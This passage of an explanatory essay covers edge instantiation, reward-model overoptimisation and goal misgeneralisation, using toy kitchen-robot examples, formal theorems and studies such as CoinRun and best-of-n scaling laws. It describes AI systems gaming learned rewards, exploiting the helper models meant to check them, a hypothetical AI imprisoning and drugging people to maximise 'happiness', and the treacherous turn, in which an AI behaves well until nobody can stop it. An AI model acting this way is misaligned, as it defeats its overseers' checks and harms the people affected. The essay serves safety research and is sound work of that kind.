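With t = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, roughly the size of a small photo file. The paper predicts far larger numbers. One outcome for the coding agent is a whole future of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the goal would have to cover millions or billions of alternatives because any single outcome is probably out of reach. The bound reaches that size only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of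 another, whereas the purpose of learning a concept is to generalise. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of outcomes but not between them. The paper argues that this would not help much, assuming also that similar outcomes are about equally attainable.

The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how many bits a real goal needs. It is more useful when combined with Goldilocks' Law, another result in the paper. Under a mild condition, for any limit on the information in U, however low, some U within that limit beats the harmless baseline if the agent optimises it only gently. If the limit is below the theorem's bound, the same U leads to catastrophe when a fully capable agent maximises it. The specification error is identical in both cases, so it can't explain the difference in outcome.

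So the two failures also have different remedies. Limiting the search can prevent the grid failure and the wax burrito, but a robot that took the first acceptable sale would still sell the day's stock if the caterer rang first. Rewriting the goal would prevent that sale, but it would prevent the grid failure only if the new goal were right about everything the agent might try.

### Missing requirements and misjudged ones

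The reply works better for some cases of edge instantiation than for others. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) counts it as an error when a proxy leaves out a requirement or wrongly assesses one that it tries to measure. Extreme genuine members usually come from a missing requirement, and false positives from a wrong assessment.

In the flooded workshop, the goal left out the dry floor. The harm would remain even with perfect learning, which is Amodei and colleagues' test for a wrong objective. The people who set the goal could have found the omission by asking whether they minded a flood. Adding a term for the floor is the right repair, although they may not think of every missing term. Only the reply's point about timing holds. People who fill cauldrons normally keep the floor dry anyway, so the omission does no harm until a search reaches plans that flood it. Extreme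 genuine members are therefore specification errors, but ordinary use can hide them.

The wax burrito is a much better case for the reply. The owner asked for a burrito, wanted a burrito and labelled all forty items correctly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes incorrect specifications from underspecified ones, where several goals fit the training data but differ on new cases. The robot's examples were underspecified in this sense, and better examples could have removed the error without changing what the owner asked for.

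Whether we still call this a specification error depends on what we count as the specification. When a developer trains a language model against a reward model, the reward model's score is the language model's stated goal. If the reward model gives a bad answer an absurdly high score, that goal is wrong, even though the mistake began in what the reward model learned.

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar distinguish five versions of a goal in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (2019). The ideal specification describes the designer's wishes perfectly, and the model specification is the best approximation that the chosen formalism allows. The design specification is the goal that the designer actually states, and the implementation specification is the code that runs. The revealed specification is the goal we would infer from the system's behaviour. Each step from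 one version to the next can introduce a different problem.

| Gap between versions | Typical problem | Variant of Goodhart's law |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal and model | The formalism can't express the designer's wishes exactly | Regressional |
| Model and design | Specification gaming and side effects | Extremal |
| Design and implementation | Tampering, such as overwriting the reward | Causal |
| Implementation and revealed | Failures of robustness, such as unsafe exploration | No single variant |

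The row for extremal Goodhart, the variant closest to edge instantiation, contains two kinds of failure. In a boat-racing game, following the track was a local peak of the score, but going in circles and hitting the same reward blocks scored higher. With a side effect such as a broken vase, the intended behaviour reaches the highest possible score, but so do many bad options, because U doesn't vary with something we care about. The cauldron example, with its score of 0 or 1, is nearly a tie like this, but the flood made success very slightly more probable, which was enough for the agent to choose it.

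The mapping puts both failures under specification, which favours the reduction. The wax burrito is harder to place. If the owner's labels are the design specification, the robot's faulty rule appears only later, and the wax burrito is a failure of robustness. If the learned rule is the stated goal, the wax burrito belongs with the boat. Krakovna and Kumar are unsure that the model specification marks the border between regressional and extremal effects, since a badly chosen formalism might also cause extremal ones. They also don't know where to put adversarial Goodhart, because an adversary can exploit a difference between almost any two versions.

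### A theorem about what the goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models missing requirements formally and turns Russell's remark about unconstrained variables into a theorem. The model describes the world as a list of features, and people want more of each one. Each feature has a lower bound, and because resources are limited, the features can't all be high at once. V depends on all the features, while U depends only on some of them and rises whenever one of those rises.

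As Neth restates the theorem, if optimisation converges to a state where U is as high as possible, every feature that U doesn't depend on is at its lower bound in that state. This follows from the competition for resources behind Russell's remark. If such a feature were still above its bound, the system could raise U by lowering that feature slightly and using the freed resources to increase one that U does depend on.

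Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. V is the sum of these four features, and their squares can total at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers optimise those two. V rises, levels off and then falls. If U is the sum of revenue and engagement and no feature can go below zero, the search ends with those two at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. V is then about 14.1, compared with 20 if all four features were at 5.

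The theorem alone doesn't show that this outcome is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that a state with every unmentioned feature at its minimum may not even be suboptimal. In Neth's example of happiness x and beauty y, where V = x + y, U = x and 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, the result depended on the starting point. Following the search in stages shows where the harm occurs.

Suppose the system first uses up any spare resources, and only then starts to trade beauty for happiness.

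| Stage | Start at (3, 3) | V | Start at (2, 2) | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3) | 6 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| Spare resources used up | (3.58, 3) | 6.58 | (4, 2) | 6 |
| Beauty traded away | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

Both people would have done better to stop early. The end of the process is especially wasteful, because raising happiness by the last quarter of a unit, from x = 4 to x = 4.25, reduces beauty by two units. In both cases, U was a good guide to V only while there were resources to spare. The error of omission was there from the first step, but it became harmful only when the search was nearly finished.

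Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a condition, which Neth calls Compactness, for when we can be sure that optimisation will do harm. Roughly, it requires that changing the world far enough in any direction either takes more resources than we have or pushes V below any given level. They prove that Compactness holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy can push V below any given level, provided that some feature that the proxy omits has a low enough lower bound.

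Neth objects that the condition is too weak, because the lower bound may not be low enough. Compactness holds in the happiness example, but the person at (2, 2) still gains because beauty can't fall below zero. If beauty could fall to −1, V would end at about 3.3 and the same person would lose. The person goes from gaining to losing when the bound drops below about −0.26, but Compactness holds both above and below that value.

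He also objects that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes every V with a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we replace x + y with

$$V = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x+y)}},$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. This V ranks every state exactly as before, so maximising happiness alone goes wrong in the same way. But now every affordable state is better than −1, however far we go, and Compactness fails. A condition that changes its verdict when we merely rescale V can't be what explains the failure.

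Neth proposes two conditions in its place. **Minimal Balance** requires every state that is best by V to have at least one unmentioned feature above its lower bound. The theorem then implies that the best state by U is never best by V. **Actual Balance** requires that some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than today. The theorem then implies that maximising U eventually leaves us worse off than doing nothing would have. Minimal Balance holds for both people in the example. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where every state without beauty is worse than the present, but fails at (2, 2).

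Actual Balance is close to the conclusion it is used to prove. We already know that all unmentioned features will hit their bounds, so assuming that one of them doing so would be worse than the status quo leaves little to prove. But the condition does give the people who set a goal a question they can answer without measuring V. Neth's example is an academic department that maximises its number of publications. Its members need only ask whether they would rather keep things as they are than publish any number of insignificant papers.

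The model has limits that matter for edge instantiation. Its guarantees concern the long run and give no estimate of how soon the harm begins. Neth adds that outside events or a lack of control might stop a system from driving every unmentioned feature to its minimum. The model also assumes that U makes no errors in measuring the features it mentions, so the theorem covers extreme but genuine members, not the wax burrito. Marklund and colleagues' model allows U to misjudge any outcome, but its result requires the stronger assumptions about generalisation.

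### Two AIs that seemed to want people to be happy

These models are based on the assumption that the system pursues a definite U. Nate Soares of MIRI questions this in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023), where he describes two AIs that behave identically in training. Both tell people jokes, buy them flowers and listen when they need someone to talk to.

One AI has learned a concept of happiness and pursues it. Once it is more capable, it puts every human in a separate, heavily defended cell and pumps them full of opiates. Its concept matched ours while it was weak but diverges at extremes that only a strong AI can reach, so this is edge instantiation. The other AI had a mixture of goals, such as basic desires for energy and memory, which happened to balance out as kind behaviour in training, but it never pursued happiness. Greater capability upsets the balance, and the AI uses most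 of the universe for things that involve little happiness.

Soares separates the two failures because they need different fixes. For the AI with the opiates, we have to make its concept of happiness match ours even in the most extreme cases it will encounter. That would not help the AI with mixed goals, which has to acquire a single concept to pursue before anyone can correct that concept. He compares this second AI to humans, who evolved under selection for passing on their genes but never had genetic fitness as a goal, so they did not invent condoms by misunderstanding that goal.

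Soares has often met people who think that the opiates are a "skill issue", and that a smarter AI would know what we mean by happiness. He agrees that it would know, and notes that GPT-4 could already explain why drugging isolated people shouldn't count. But a system can have two different concepts that we would call "happiness": the target that its rewards have shaped, and the description it has learned of what humans mean. In training, both concepts favor the same jokes and flowers, so the rewards don't make them match in other situations. As with Hibbard's machine and the mannequins, improving the description doesn't change the target. Linking the two is a separate task, which proposals to make an AI uncertain about its goal try to accomplish.

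Several readers disputed the distinction. One argued that both AIs have the wrong goal, and that the difference between one clean goal and a jumble of them is a matter of degree. That is correct in terms of U and V, but the two AIs still need different repairs. Another reader would call the opiates case misspecification, because an AI rewarded for making people happy still does well by that standard. This reader would reserve "misgeneralisation" for the mixed goals.

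That assumes the people in the cells are happy, and a third reader suspected that it matters whether they are. If they are happy, the cells are an extreme but genuine case of happiness, and the mistake was to ask for happiness without mentioning freedom or company. If they are not, the cells are a false positive that a perfectly learned concept of happiness would have ruled out.

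## Edge instantiation and distributional shift

The kitchen robot trained on forty items, none of which was a wax burrito or a green one. It later made a wax burrito and threw away a green one, so unfamiliarity seems to explain both mistakes. Perhaps edge instantiation is therefore a kind of distributional shift, and broader training data would prevent it.

D is again the training distribution, and Q is the distribution in use. A distributional shift is any difference between the two. It is passive if its causes have nothing to do with the system's score. For instance, the tortilla supplier would have closed regardless of how the robot scored green burritos. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) lists three common sources of a mismatch: training data that never represented the real cases, change over time, and inputs that an adversary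 has altered. The first two are passive. The list does not include the system's own search, although the paper adds that a system that keeps learning from its own behaviour shifts its training data with every update.

### How much a shift can raise the error rate

Suppose the learned rule h misjudges a fraction e of the cases in D, and the shift makes no case more than k times as likely as before, so that Q(x) ≤ k D(x) for every x. Then the new error rate is at most k times e:

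$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h)=\sum_{x:\,h(x)\neq c(x)}Q(x)\;\le\;k\sum_{x:\,h(x)\neq c(x)}D(x)=k\,e.$$

The sums run over the misjudged cases, each of which has become at most k times as likely. We don't need to know which cases they are. The correct labels c must stay the same, so the bound doesn't cover a concept shift, such as the beans that spoil within a day.

Suppose e is 0.1 percent. If split burritos become three times as common and nothing else increases by a larger factor, k is 3 and the error rate can't exceed 0.3 percent.

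Now suppose the robot draws n recipes at random from D and makes the one with the highest score. The robot can make only a recipe it has drawn, and the chance of drawing recipe x at least once in n attempts is at most n times D(x), so k is n. The bound is 1 percent with ten recipes and 100 percent with a thousand, at which point it no longer limits the probability.

In this kind of search, the robot can make a misjudged recipe only if at least one of its n draws is misjudged, which has probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. That is 63 percent for a thousand draws and over 99.99 percent for ten thousand. The chance of making a misjudged recipe is this high when the misjudged recipes outscore all the others, as in Garrabrant's bounded example, where a search of a thousand draws selected the one bad option 63 percent of the time.

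A search for the single best recipe in a large set has no useful k. If D covers a million recipes evenly and the robot always makes the best one, that recipe becomes a million times as likely as it is under D. If the best recipe never occurs in D, no finite k exists.

But the same is true of the green burritos, which never occurred in the old kitchen. By this measure a passive shift can be as extreme as a search, so k alone can't distinguish the two failures. It only limits how much probability can move, wherever it goes.

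### Whether the search is itself a shift

The simplest argument for counting edge instantiation as distributional shift is that the definition of a shift doesn't mention causes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, takes this view of language models. It defines a reward model's generalisation gap as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on the answers that people compared and how well it predicts them on the optimised system's answers. The harder we optimise, the less those two sets of answers may resemble each other. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* similarly describes strong optimisation as pushing a system into regions rarely covered by its evaluator's training data.

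This description is correct, and it explains why the owner's accuracy figure of 98 percent didn't protect her from the wax. It leaves out how the search chooses the new cases. Let u be the fraction of ordinary options that score below x. Taking the best of n draws makes x about

$$n\,u^{\,n-1}$$

times as likely as it was. For n = 1,000, an option that outscores 99 percent of the others becomes less likely, at about 0.04 times its old probability. One that outscores 99.9 percent becomes 368 times as likely, and the very top option becomes 1,000 times as likely. The score alone determines these factors. A change of supplier, by contrast, may bring in more of the items that the robot overrates, or of those it underrates, or of those it judges correctly.

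The two problems therefore lead to different mistakes. The green tortillas made the robot reject good burritos, but when it searches for the best burrito, the mistakes that reach the customer are burritos it rated too highly. Searching also becomes more dangerous as the robot gets better at it, whereas the change in tortillas does not depend on how well the robot searches.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, put a number on the worst that such a search can do. Their robot starts with N ordinary plans and puts more weight on those that a learned score prefers. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score's error across the N plans, and let s measure how unevenly the robot weights them. It is 0 for equal weights and √(N − 1) if all the weight goes to one plan. The true gain from searching can then fall short of the predicted gain by at most

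$$\sigma\,s.$$

The shortfall is this large when the score overrates each plan in proportion to the extra weight the plan receives. If the score overrates every plan by the same amount, σ is zero and the search does no harm. Huang and colleagues had earlier proved a looser bound of this type for language models.

If a robot always takes the top-scoring plan, the shortfall can grow like √N, but the predicted gain usually grows much more slowly. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5. With 4 plans, the top score is on average about 1.03 above the mean and the largest possible shortfall is 0.87, so the robot gains at least 0.16 on average. With 100 plans it could lose about 2.5, and with 1,000 about 12.6. These are worst cases, because real errors rarely line up with the search so exactly. A passive shift would line up with the errors only by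 coincidence.

The flooded workshop is harder to describe as distributional shift. The agent correctly identified a full cauldron, so its error rate is zero under both D and Q, whatever k is. False positives like the wax burrito can reasonably count as a shift that the search has caused and directed. When the search finds an extreme but genuine member of the concept, the shift only exposes an omission in the goal.

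### When the options change but the world does not

Suppose the owner gives the robot a key to the cleaning cupboard, where she has always kept a box of candles. Her customers and deliveries are the same as yesterday, and so is the robot's score. The only change is that the robot has more options, which now include using the wax from the candles.

Arbital's *Context disaster* describes this kind of change on a larger scale. An AI behaves well during development, then becomes more intelligent or gains new resources, and the same goal now selects something harmful. Write Π₁ for the narrow set of policies that the AI can invent and carry out at first, Π₂ for the wider set it has later, and set V to zero for the choice of never running the AI. Leaving out the details about who believes what at which time, the condition is

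$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid \pi_1^{*}] > 0 > \mathbb{E}[V\mid \pi_2^{*}], \qquad \pi_i^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi_i}\mathbb{E}[U\mid\pi].$$

U and V are the same on both sides. An unforeseen maximum has the same structure, except that its narrow set contains the options the programmers thought of, not the options the AI actually had during testing. Distributional shift can therefore mislead even a programmer who relies only on observed behaviour.

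The article uses this idea to answer the philosopher John Danaher, who described a "safety test objection" to worries about AI catastrophe. The objection is that developers can test an AI rigorously in a constrained environment and release it only if it proves friendly. Arbital compares the tests to random draws from a barrel, which support statistical guarantees only about later draws from the same barrel. A more capable AI with more options is like a different barrel, so the earlier tests provide no such guarantee about its behavior.

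Taken alone, that argument would also cast doubt on inferences that nobody questions. The mass of an electron before 2017 and its mass afterwards are also two barrels, strictly speaking, but nobody hesitates to infer one from the other. Arbital makes this point and accepts that we need particular reasons to distrust an inference from weak AIs to strong ones. Its reasons include goals that a learning algorithm fitted only to the early options, patches that blocked one bad plan without removing the tendency behind it, and Goodhart's curse, which gets worse as the option set grows. According to the article, people who expect alignment to be difficult would rate their surprise at such a failure at about 1 on a scale from 1 to 10.

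These reasons make a context disaster plausible, but we can't use them to predict when one will happen. Not every failure of this kind comes from a larger option set. Arbital separately describes the treacherous turn, in which an AI already knows that its goals differ from ours and behaves well until nobody can stop it.

Whether the key to the cupboard causes a distributional shift depends on which cases we count. The distribution of dishes that the robot makes has changed completely, although the kitchen's deliveries have the same distribution as before. Checking the deliveries for unfamiliar items is a standard precaution against shift, but someone who checked only those would get no warning.

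### The coin at the end of the level

A well-known experiment provides the opposite case, in which a learned goal failed when the environment changed, without any search for extremes. Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the trained agent on levels with the coin placed at random.

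The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, where the agent would have got stuck or died. The stated goal was correct, since a run that misses the coin earns no points. But in every training level, going right had worked as well as going for the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

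Another test suggests that the agent was not looking for the highest score it could find. The agent had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An actor searching for the position the critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but this one walked through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor and the critic had learned different wrong goals, so this agent may be closer to the AI with mixed goals that Soares described than to the one with a clean but faulty concept of happiness.

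If the coin is always at the end in training, the test levels have no finite k, so the bound on error rates gives no limit. The researchers also trained agents with randomly placed coins in 2 percent of the levels. Any test level is then at most 50 times as likely in the test as in training, so k is at most 50, and an agent that failed in 0.1 percent of its training levels could fail in at most 5 percent of the test levels. Randomly placing those few coins greatly improved the results. The bound doesn't fully explain the improvement, because an agent that ignored every randomly placed coin would have failed in at most 2 percent of its training levels, and the bound would then allow it to fail in every test level. The learner must have learned the right goal from a weak incentive.

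Later work found that learners can do well even where the bound gives no guarantee. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with training coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent then found coins in all parts of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent using a method called ACE kept learning in the changed levels without reward information and learned to go for the coin. But more variety doesn't always work so quickly. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right part of a maze, it kept using location as a guide until the area containing the cheese was quite large.

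Adding varied examples is a good remedy for the coin problem because the experimenters knew in advance what would change. In the kitchen, the owner would have to make the top-scoring recipe 2 percent of her training examples to bring k down to 50 for that recipe, but she learns which recipe it is only when the robot searches. After she retrains the system, another recipe has the top score.

### Measuring how far a search travels

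People can directly measure the effect of a search on a learned score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, was the first careful attempt, in 2022. Human judgments were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one it scored higher in each pair. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the small models and checked the results with the gold model. In our notation, the small model is U and the gold model is V.

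The same language model wrote both the labelled pairs and the candidates for best-of-n sampling, so each candidate came from the same distribution as the answers U was trained on. Only the selection changed the distribution, which makes this a nearly pure case of shift caused by search.

To measure the size of the shift, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(Q(x)/D(x)) over the answers that the optimised system gives. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n, the ratio Q(x)/D(x) is the factor nuⁿ⁻¹ from before, and averaging its logarithm gives

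$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The KL formula gives 1.4 for 10 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the formula is, strictly speaking, an upper limit, and the search can only return answers that the original model could have written. Whether the search finds a rare exploit depends on how often the model writes it and how many candidates we draw. KL is the average of the same logarithm, whose largest value is log n, so KL is the average counterpart of log k.

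With d for the square root of KL, the average gold score followed two simple curves, one for each method of optimisation:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

R is the improvement over the original language model, and α and β depend on the method and the reward model. The gold score rises and then falls while the small model's score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the improvement is zero. The researchers chose this curve using searches of up to 1,000 candidates and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

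The fall matters because regressional Goodhart with independent noise that is normal or tightly bounded would only slow the rise. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, as the selected answers leave the range in which the small model is reliable. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers without limit. Larger reward models had smaller values of β. A larger language model started with better answers and so gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

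Distance alone doesn't determine the damage. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and the paper warns against comparing methods by KL. A system can move a long way in directions that the reward ignores without changing either score, while a small, well-aimed change may alter its behaviour drastically. *ARMOR* (2026) notes that a KL penalty discourages answers that were unlikely before training, but that a model can still collapse onto a few shortcuts that were already among its usual answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one shortcut, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Apologies are ordinary, but they become a problem when a system apologises all the time.

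Later studies have mostly confirmed the shape of the curves and filled in the causes. Some methods train a language model on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fits them too. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a hacking threshold, the number of candidates at which the true reward stops rising. If r(u) is the average true value of an answer that outscores a fraction u of the others, the threshold n satisfies

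$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{\,n-1}\,du=0.$$

In Garrabrant's example the threshold is 31 draws, at which V averages about 939 out of a possible 999. Each further draw improves the best ordinary option drawn by less, while the risk of finding the bad option keeps growing. If a fraction e of the options is worthless and scores highest, the two effects balance at about 1/√e draws. Searching with a rule that has an error rate of 0.1 percent may therefore become unsafe long before a thousand candidates.

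Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the rise and fall for questions with answers that someone can check. The search succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. With few candidates, the kind with the higher mean tends to win. With many, the kind with the larger spread wins, because the highest of m scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log m). So if correct answers score better on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls towards zero. The wrong answers catch up at around

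$$n^{*}=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

candidates. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it is about 3,000. The formula is a rough guide, since it ignores how many of the answers are correct, but it shows that a slight difference in spread can hide from any small test. The question, the language model and the reward model are all the same before and after the turning point.

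How far we can safely search also depends on how much the reward model has learned. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but could not find a clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If people have made M comparisons and the optimised system may move at most K from the original, measured by KL, the achievable gain grows roughly as

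$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

Once K exceeds log M, more searching can't raise this limit. The researchers tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates for each question. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. Log M alone explained 99.0 percent, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Under the simplified law, 500 times as many comparisons raise the best achievable gain by only about 40 percent. The derivation assumes that the true values of different answers are independent and normally distributed. The law gives an upper limit on what a search can gain, but doesn't predict how much V falls when a search goes too far.

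Recent results from robotics show the same decline outside language. Bakshi and Bose had simulated robots plan by trying 256 short action sequences at each step and weighting them by a score learned from human preferences. The planner used the simulator's exact physics, so it predicted the effects of its actions without error. In one task, where a robot arm had to open a drawer, a policy that imitated earlier demonstrations succeeded in all 10 runs. One author then labelled 300 pairs of clips without knowing which was better, and matched the true ranking on 97.6 percent of the pairs where they chose a winner. With a score learned from these labels, the weakest search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but beyond a certain search strength, every setting left it shut in all 20.

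Across the tested settings, harder search cut the true return by up to 76 percent, while the learned scores still agreed with 75 to 97 percent of the held-out preference labels. Those labels came from D, so they couldn't show what happened to the plans that the search favoured. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar problem with a reward model that judges robots from images, where the evaluation hid errors on the outcomes that optimisation makes more common.

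More labels helped in some of Bakshi and Bose's tasks. With 2,000 synthetic labels instead of 500, hard search became safe in the drawer task, but it still reduced the return from 977 to 319 in a task where the arm slides a plate. Some losses had causes other than the learned score. When a simulated one-legged robot planned with the true reward, harder search lowered its return from 575 to 396, because the robot planned only 20 steps ahead and often fell over later.

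## Edge instantiation and attack by an adversary

The planner for Bakshi and Bose's robot arm searched for high scores and found plans that the learned score overrated, so the arm left the drawer shut, though nobody wanted it to. The prankster chose his plaster burrito to make the robot fail. This difference in motive has little practical importance if the planner and the prankster find the same errors and the same repairs stop both. Otherwise, a kitchen can be safe from its own robot and still be vulnerable to the prankster.

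### What an adversary wants, knows and can change

A claim that a system is secure means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants to achieve, what they know about the system and what they can change.

NIST lists two aims besides integrity violations like the prankster's. A rival restaurant might try to cause an availability breakdown by piling so many items onto the counter that the robot can't keep up. Or it might attempt a privacy compromise by giving the robot test items and using its scores to work out what the owner's burritos are like. Only the integrity violation resembles edge instantiation, since the other two could succeed even if the robot judged every item correctly.

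Gray-box attackers fall between white-box and black-box attackers, and might know a model's design but not its parameters. White-box access is a strong assumption, but researchers study it to see how a system performs in the worst case.

The most important difference between attacks for this comparison is what the attacker can change. In a poisoning attack, the attacker creates an error by tampering with the training, for example by slipping a wax cylinder labelled "burrito" in among the owner's forty items. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model alone and exploits an existing error by altering the items it classifies. Edge instantiation is like evasion in this respect, because the robot's search finds errors in its concept of a burrito without changing the concept.

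### A photograph with an invisible change

Evasion attacks use adversarial examples. If c is the correct labelling and h is the learned rule, as before, then an adversarial example is an input x′ close to an ordinary input x, with

$$d(x,x')\le\varepsilon,\qquad c(x')=c(x),\qquad h(x')\neq c(x').$$

Here d measures how different the two inputs are, and ε is the largest difference the attacker may make. The right answer is the same for both inputs, but the model gets the altered one wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described such examples for image classifiers in 2013, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from the research nonprofit FAR.AI.

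A simplified classifier shows how an invisible change can have such a large effect. Suppose it looks at a grey photograph with 65,536 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive. A photograph of a cat gets a total of 2. The attacker now darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one, each by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The total falls by

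$$65{,}536\times 0.01\times\tfrac{1}{255}\approx 2.57,$$

to −0.57, and the classifier no longer sees a cat. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change by tossing a coin, the changes would nearly all have cancelled out, and the total would typically have moved by about 0.01. The classifier can therefore be very reliable on blurred or noisy photographs and still fail on this one.

Real classifiers are more complicated, but they have the same weakness. The FAR.AI article cites a defence called DiffPure, one of the best at the time, which classified 74 percent of unaltered test images correctly. When an attacker could change the images by up to 4/255, its accuracy fell to 43 percent.

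The altered photograph is almost identical to an ordinary picture, whereas the wax burrito is unlike anything the owner has ever served. The photograph also makes the classifier reject a genuine cat. An adversary can use both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances, but a search for the highest score never reveals wrong rejections.

Besides making tiny alterations to an image, attackers can rotate it, cover part of it with a printed patch, or search real photographs for ones that the model misjudges. In the last case, the attacker only selects, much as best-of-n sampling does, but uses a different selection rule.

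### Two searches over the same three options

Suppose a system accepts anything with a score U of at least 5, and there are three options. A has a score of 9 and an intended value V of 9. B has a score of 10 and a value of −5, and C has a score of 6 and a value of −100. An optimiser and an adversary choose by different rules:

$$x_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{x}\,U(x),\qquad x_{\text{adv}}=\arg\min_{x:\;U(x)\ge 5}V(x).$$

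The optimiser looks for a high U and chooses B. It would have chosen A if B's U had been two points lower. The adversary looks for a low V among the options that pass the test, and chooses C. The optimiser would never choose C, because C has the lowest U of the three.

These are the results of some possible repairs:

| Change | Optimiser takes | Adversary takes |
|---|---|---|
| None | B (V = −5) | C (V = −100) |
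| Remove B | A (V = 9) | C (V = −100) |
| Add D, with U = 11 and V = 10 | D (V = 10) | C (V = −100) |
| Remove C | B (V = −5) | B (V = −5) |
| Accept only scores of 7 or more | B (V = −5) | B (V = −5) |
| Accept only scores of 10 or more | B (V = −5) | B (V = −5) |

Removing B or adding a better option makes the optimiser safe but has no effect on the adversary. A stricter test limits the adversary but does not change what the optimiser does, because it was already choosing from the highest-scoring options. If the test is too strict, it also rejects A, the only good option.

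In general, an optimiser is safe if U is right about the highest-scoring option, no matter how many lower-scoring options U gets wrong. Safety from an adversary requires U to be right about every option it accepts.

Few real attackers minimise V. A supplier who wants to get rid of cheap filling doesn't care whether the customers enjoy it, and will choose the cheapest filling that passes the robot's inspection. Attackers have many different aims, and *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* calls adversarial Goodhart an extremely broad category, defined by agents, whereas the other variants are defined by statistics. The adversary in the table is a worst case, and the harm the supplier does will usually lie between B and C.

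### The case that the two are one problem

Many plans for aligning AI use a helper system, such as a reward model, to train or check a main system. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that training the main system to raise the helper's score puts the two in an adversarial relationship, even if neither has hostile intentions. The main system can get a higher score by exploiting the helper's mistakes, so training encourages it to do so. The "adversary" may be just stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in small steps.

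On this view, the danger depends on how much the main system gains by fooling the helper. The article rates the risk as high for reinforcement learning with a reward model. It rates the risk as only low to medium for imitation learning, because a system that copies demonstrations gains little by exploiting anything. The ratings are the researchers' subjective judgments.

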